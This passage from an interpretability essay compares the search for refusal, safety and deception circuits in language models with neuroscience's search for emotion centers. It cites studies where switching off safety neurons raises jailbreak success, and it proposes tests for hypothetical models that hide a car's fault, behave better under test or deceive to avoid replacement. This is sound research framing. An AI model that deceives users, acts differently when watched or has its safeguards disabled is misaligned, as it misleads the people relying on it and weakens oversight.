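The way researchers score answers also affects which parts of a model they identify. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used one score for whether an answer contained a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and another for whether it contained harmful content. If damaging part of a model makes it respond to a request for bomb instructions with gibberish, it has not refused, but its answer is safe. A study that used only the refusal score would count the damaged part as a safety part, while a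 study that used only the harmful-content score might not.

Refusal may also depend on different information in different models. Reblitz-Richardson found directions that distinguish moral from neutral text, then swapped only the activity along those directions between matched requests. In OLMo-3, swapping along 16 of these directions reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A single harm direction did about as well for refusal, at 33%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal.

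So refusal seems to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo and on broader moral content in Llama. The evidence for OLMo comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal includes zero.

### Language, training and design

A model may also handle the same kind of harmful request differently in different languages. Zhang and colleagues identified safety neurons separately for several languages in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On one benchmark, switching off each language's own safety neurons raised the average attack success rate by 26 percentage points in Qwen and 37 in Llama. Switching off only those shared with English raised it by 9 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama in the non-English languages. Switching off random neurons made little difference.

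Zhang and colleagues call the second effect comparable to the first and conclude that other languages rely on English safety neurons. Their figures suggest that the unshared neurons also matter, though the comparison is rough because the shared sets are smaller and the first average includes English. Liang and colleagues found similarly mixed results in MLPs, where amplifying English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but languages with little training data shared fewer safety neurons with English and with each other.

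Kompella and Mahajan's results suggest that how much languages share depends on the layer. At layer 11 of Sarvam, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages have a cosine of about 0.90. English and each Indian language also share five to seven of the ten experts whose use correlates most with harmful prompts at that layer, but at most two in the last layer. The model may detect harm in much the same way in every language but use different experts to generate the refusal.

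Noise could produce the same drop. If no expert in the last layer responded much to harm, each language's top ten would be mostly random, and the lists would hardly overlap. Choosing the top ten twice for the same language, from separate halves of the prompts, would test this. If those two lists also hardly overlapped, the lack of overlap between languages would be weak evidence about where each language's refusals come from.

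Reblitz-Richardson applied such a check to versions of OLMo from before and after it learned to refuse. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests in the earlier version had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction, so most of the refusal direction is new. Noise explains almost none of the difference, because both directions had a reliability of 0.99 and correcting for it raises the cosine only to 0.156. A direction for moral content changed much less. Its cosine was 0.757 after the first stage of post-training, which suggests that much of the moral representation dates from pretraining.

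Where refusal is found also depends on the kind of post-training. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about safety, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect. Preference training spread the effect over several MLPs.

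In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, plain imitation and preference training both had fairly even effects across the tested parts. Some of the effects of preference training may come from the data, because it required pairs of answers and so used a different set of prompts. The comparison between plain imitation and reasoning is cleaner, and it shows that even a careful map of refusal in one version of Llama may not hold for another version with the same design.

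The contrast between ordinary and mixture-of-experts models is one of the few findings with some independent support. Qi and colleagues found that safety-critical weights shift toward MLP experts in late layers, and one of their models was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kompella and Mahajan used a different method and found that the experts in that model's last layer contributed most to writing a refusal. But experts hold most of the weights in mixture-of-experts models, so any search over weights is likely to select many expert weights. Kompella and Mahajan's method also favors late layers.

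### What this means for "deception"

"Deception" is probably at least as broad a term as "safety". A model can state something it represents as false, leave out a fact the user needs, hide a forbidden action, behave better when it detects a test, or write dialogue for a character who lies. These cases may involve different parts of the network.

Researchers could test this the way Wang, Kragel and Satpute tested fear, by training a probe on one kind of deception and testing it on the others. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time on new examples of the kind it was trained on but only 55% on another kind, where guessing would give 50%. Then either the word "deception" covers different things or the probe has learned something particular to its training examples. If it is right only 60% of the time even on the kind it was trained on, researchers can conclude little from its failure on other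 kinds, because the probe is too unreliable. Until they have run this test, researchers who claim to have located deception should name the kind they studied.

A proper pooled test of safety locations would start with a common set of many independently trained models. The set would include ordinary and mixture-of-experts designs, and versions from before and after post-training. Brain-imaging studies usually scan new people, but interpretability researchers keep studying the same few models. Ten studies of Llama-2-7b-chat can show whether methods agree about that model, but not whether other models work the same way.

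The researchers would also need to agree on definitions and use the same prompts to test separately for recognizing harm, producing a refusal and avoiding harmful content. They would report the effect of every part they tested, because listing only the parts with the largest effects would repeat the problem of pooling published peaks in brain imaging. For comparison, they would test random parts of the same kind and size, and harmless tasks that need similar abilities. Repeating each analysis on separate halves of the prompts would measure its reliability.

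The choice of layer can change how models compare. Reblitz-Richardson measured how unequally the refusal signal responded to adding and removing harmful content. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82, which made it look fundamentally different from OLMo. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and the data did not clearly distinguish the two models. Llama's refusal is apparently settled before layer 16, so measuring there is too late. Comparing models at the same percentage of depth would not solve this, because they may reach the same stage at different depths. Reblitz-Richardson also published the planned tests in advance and reported the smallest effects those tests could detect, which makes a negative result easier to interpret.

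Applying five methods and three definitions of "safety" to each of 20 models would give researchers 300 maps to compare. If maps with the same definition agreed regardless of method, that would show that "safety" covers several things, each with a fairly stable location. If maps agreed only when they used the same method, that would suggest that the methods were producing the locations. If maps agreed within each model but not between models, each model would have its own arrangement, and there would be no general answer to where safety is located.

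## How far a network is like a brain for this purpose

The search for emotion centers may have failed because brain scanners were inadequate, or because brains don't produce emotions in dedicated centers. If the scanners were the problem, the failure is weak evidence about language models, because researchers can inspect every part of a model. If brains don't have emotion centers, better instruments won't find them.

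### What better instruments fix

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who works on artificial networks, lists ways in which studying these networks is easier than studying brains. Neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and they lose access when a probe comes out or an animal dies. A network's neurons never tire or change, so a researcher can record all of them on millions of inputs, without noise, and record more later. All of a network's weights are available, whereas a wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers can also silence any neuron in a network or set it to any value, and different laboratories can study the same network. For example, the essay's author and colleagues all know neuron 447 in one layer of the image network InceptionV1 as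 a car detector.

Image networks are also easier to study than brains because many of their neurons are copies of each other that look at different parts of the picture. Early vision in InceptionV1 therefore has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a person to study one by one, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. This advantage applies less to language models. They reuse their weights at every token position, but even small ones have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons.

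The table lists the main problems of brain imaging and what becomes of each in a language model.

| Problem in brain imaging | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Blood flow stands in for neural activity | Gone: researchers read the activations themselves |
| A voxel mixes many thousands of neurons | Gone, though one neuron may respond to several unrelated things |
| The signal lags by seconds | Gone: every layer and token has its own record |
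| Scans can't show causes | Mostly gone: researchers can change any activation |
| Studies have 20 or 30 volunteers | Gone for prompts, but most studies cover only a few models |
| People's brains differ, so averaging blurs the map | Gone within one model, but separately trained models have no common map |
| Laboratory emotions are mild | Partly gone, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test |
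| Studies publish only their peaks | Avoidable, if researchers publish every part's score |
| Many tests produce false positives | Remains |
| The result depends on the comparison condition | Remains |
| Activity in a part has several possible explanations | Remains |
| One word may cover several states | Remains |

Some problems with studying the brain disappear in neural networks, including those that make pooled scans weak evidence against small emotion circuits. When researchers could control selected neurons in mice, they found a group for fighting that a scan would probably have missed. So the best argument against applying the lesson of the failed search to networks is that emotion researchers never had the tools to find what interpretability researchers are looking for. But the problems of interpreting measurements remain, because even a perfect recording of a neuron doesn't show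 what the neuron is for.

### A chip with no hidden parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, using a simulation that records all 3,510 of its transistors. They used the start-up of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the researchers could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience gave the right answer.

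In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that the other games happened not to need. A brain researcher might have mistaken the ones necessary only for Donkey Kong for transistors specialized for that game.

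Other methods were also misleading. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in small areas, a rough equivalent of an fMRI signal, had rhythms like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring which areas influence each other found, correctly, that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Patterns of activity across all the transistors matched the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

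The study shows that lesion tests can mislead, not that functions lack locations. Engineers can point to separate areas of the chip for decoding instructions, storing numbers and doing arithmetic. The tests misled because they checked whether whole games still ran, while the chip is organized by operation. According to psychological construction, fear is similarly the joint product of general operations. If deception in a language model is like Donkey Kong on the chip, a researcher could find neurons that are necessary for deception in every test and still not have found anything that represents it.

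Jonas and Kording note that lesions to the microprocessor they studied could have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to that condition by writing two prompts that differ in one word and patching activations between them. Jonas and Kording also caution against generalizing from a processor to a brain, which has far more redundancy.

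Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial networks as a testing ground for those tools because the networks roughly resemble biological ones. But training, not an engineer, determines what a network's parts do, so researchers usually have no diagram to check their answers against. In *how emotions affect llms*, a comment on the emotion vectors in Claude, the neuroscience laboratory Luo Lab similarly writes that all the components of a language model can be inspected, but the principles by which they work together are unclear.

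### From a measurement to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neuroscience and interpretability have trouble with the same steps in getting from an observation to an explanation. It proposes five principles for these steps, plus a preliminary one about measurement, and illustrates all six with a hypothetical safety case. In this case, a model that sells used cars sometimes hides a known fault from the buyer, and a researcher finds a neuron in layer 20 that is active when the model does this.

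Every finding depends on how researchers measured it. The results of activation patching, for example, can change with the way they corrupt the prompt and score the output. Researchers who find that a neuron stands out should therefore check that it still does when they corrupt the prompt differently, and when they score the whole reply instead of its first word.

Under the first principle, the choice of unit is a hypothesis. If the other neurons in layer 20 also indicate the concealment, a direction or a group of neurons may be a better unit than the single neuron.

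Second, the model may represent the concealment without using that information. Scientists can use signals from much of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of these signals predict how the person categorizes it. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change it and see whether the reply changes.

The third principle is that silencing a neuron can show that it matters to a behavior without showing what it does. If silencing the neuron makes the model disclose the fault, the neuron might represent the aim of hiding something, or it might only keep track of what the buyer doesn't know. If it tracks the buyer's knowledge, silencing it should also make the model worse at explaining engines to a beginner. Those explanations should be unaffected if it represents concealment, but other cases of hiding information should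 change. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which can't sing normally when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect on singing is larger than the region's own contribution.

The fourth principle is about how the parts depend on each other. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If two parts of the car-selling model seem to carry the concealment, the researcher could overwrite one at a single token, check whether its signal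 returns at later tokens, and then do the same to both.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with other products, training runs and models to see what stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuits kept similar algorithms across training and model sizes, even though different parts carried them out. If the same is true here, the algorithm would be a more lasting discovery than the neuron in layer 20.

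These principles are useful, but both fields could face the same gaps and still find different answers. A researcher could follow every step and conclude that a single neuron does carry the concealment. The history that Hu and colleagues recount is better evidence that the lesson from the brain applies to networks. Neuroscientists first tried to explain object recognition with single selective cells, then with populations, and then with how a population's activity changes over time. Researchers studying image networks also began with single interpretable units, even though they had access to every activation, and later found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for a task.

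### Wiring, shared streams and memory

Some structural differences between brains and networks affect how likely a function is to have a location. A contributor to *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that brains use more energy when computations are spread widely, and so tend to keep them concentrated. Transformers use no extra energy when computations are spread out. Shuffling the neurons within an MLP, along with their weights, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so it doesn't matter which neurons are next to each other. Depth is the only meaningful kind of position, because each layer builds on the output of the layers before it.

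If brains have specialized regions mainly because they keep wiring short, there is less reason to expect such regions in language models. But the tasks themselves may also lead to specialization. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues, who trained one network to categorize faces and another of the same design to categorize objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. A single network might therefore separate the tasks even without a need to keep wiring short, though training two networks separately doesn't show that it would.

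A researcher can record everything a later layer receives, because all of it comes from the residual stream vectors at the current and earlier token positions. A brain has no comparable place to measure. But the residual stream can also make a function harder to locate. What a layer writes stays in the stream, so parts that work together can be far apart, and the function may seem scattered across the network even when a few parts perform most of it.

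Attention makes it harder to say when a state is present. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that brains maintain states through recurrent activity and chemical signals, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens when needed. In one of their tests, a user said a ten-year marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in words that were the same in both versions. In early layers, the difference appeared mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, some of the difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the shared description and became large just before the model's reply.

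A model that deceives a user throughout a conversation might likewise show clear signs of the deception in its activity at only a few tokens. A researcher who expected constant activity would wrongly reject the part of the network that represents the deception as inconsistent. However, researchers can edit the stored information that attention retrieves and see whether later replies change, which they can't do with a person's memory.

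In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of damage in brains and language models. They disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter language model, gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests designed for stroke patients, and sorted its errors into types, such as words with the wrong meaning or the wrong sounds. Statistical models based on about 200 patients per test then predicted a brain lesion from each error pattern. In about two-thirds of the conditions, the predicted lesion matched the actual lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance.

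This test uses only the language model's pattern of errors, so it can't show that the mechanisms are the same, and the researchers don't claim that they are. An invented pattern would probably pass too if it resembled the error patterns of real patients.

### Faces and language do have places

Several searches for brain areas that serve other functions have succeeded, which makes the failed search for emotion centers a weaker warning. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, scanned 20 people who watched clips of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words while listening to stories, arithmetic and other sounds. By comparing responses to faces with responses to objects, they found a face area in the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, in all 20 people. They used some runs to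 pick the most selective tenth of the voxels in each area and other runs to measure the response. Most of the regions they tested responded about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to any other.

Language is similar. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* reports a network that responds to meaningful sentences but not to nonsense ones, while activity in neighboring networks stays nearly the same or falls.

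These regions are in roughly the same place in everyone. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured how much their location differs. The 52 volunteers each read sentences and lists of made-up words under several of six task conditions, such as pressing a button, remembering words or answering questions about the meaning. For each person and task, the researchers selected the 10% of voxels in each language area whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to made-up words.

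| Comparison | Share of selected voxels in common |
|---|---|
| Same person, same task | 59% |
| Same person, different tasks | 50% |
| Different people, same task | 13% |

Two random selections of a tenth of the voxels would share about 10%, so one person's map barely helps predict another's within these broad areas. Pooled emotion scans could have missed a fear region that varied this much. Marvi and colleagues found weak selectivity in every region when they included the whole area where the region might lie. The 2012 meta-analysis may have had a similar problem because it counted any peak within 10 millimeters. But Gündem and colleagues made their comparison within each person and still found shared locations only for happiness, though they didn't test fear or disgust.

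Even face perception isn't confined to one region. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, patients reported that a face looked distorted during electrical stimulation of some face-selective sites but not others, and not during sham stimulation. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes one patient in whom stimulating any of four face regions made distant ones less selective for faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* outlines a continuing dispute over whether the monkey inferotemporal cortex uses mechanisms dedicated to faces or processes all objects alike.

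The failure to find emotion centers shows that an everyday category can lack a center in a brain that has specialized regions for other things, so it doesn't refute localization in general.

### Is refusal more like a face or like fear?

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to language models, looking for units that support theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. In people, stories about false beliefs, economic games and moral intentions activate the same brain region. In the models, different tests selected units in different layers. Units for interpreting what a speaker means were concentrated in the last layers, while those for false beliefs were in the middle to late layers.

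Across 20 models and eight ways of selecting units, ablating the selected units harmed theory of mind more, on average, than ablating the least responsive ones. But only three of the eight methods showed this difference on their own. Ablating units selected with false beliefs or games harmed the models' ability to track objects about as much as it harmed theory of mind. Theory of mind therefore seems less localized in these models than in people. However, each unit was a single number in a layer's output vector, so a concept that lies along one direction could look scattered across many units.

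A researcher could test refusal by copying Gao and colleagues' design. The researcher would give the same model harmful and matched harmless requests in several settings, such as ordinary chat, another language, a choice between answering and declining, and a task that requires using software. For each setting, the researcher would select the 10% of attention heads that respond most to harmful requests, then repeat the selection on a separate half of the prompts. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set would contain about 102 heads, and two random sets would share about 10.

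If sets from the same setting shared 60 heads and sets from different settings shared 50, refusal would look like language. If the figures were 60 and 15, it would look more like fear, with different parts involved in different situations. If even sets from the same setting shared only 15, the measurements would be too unreliable for us to distinguish these two cases.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a demanding task also activated a second network, which responds to many kinds of mental effort and was active for made-up words too. Similarly, a model choosing between answering and declining might use attention heads that take part in any choice. To control for this, the harmless requests should include some that the model has to decline for reasons other than harm, such as missing information.

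Chu and colleagues' harm-detection heads have a threefold to fourfold preference for harmful prompts, which makes them at least as selective as a typical face region in the brain. Their refusal heads in Llama-2 are less selective, at about 1.6 to 1. The comparison is loose because the units differ from those of a brain scan, but it suggests that recognizing harm resembles face recognition more than refusing does. Faces, sentences and harmful requests are all kinds of input. Kompella and Mahajan found similar harm directions across languages, which fits this idea.

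Deception is more likely to resemble fear, because it depends on the situation: what the model represents as true, what the listener already knows and what the model would gain. To test this, a researcher could have a model deceive for different reasons, such as making a sale, pleasing a user or avoiding replacement. Each case should be compared with false answers the model gives by mistake, because otherwise the selected parts might respond to any false statement. If the same parts responded to deception whatever the motive, but not to honest mistakes or to lines written for a lying character, deception would be more like face perception.
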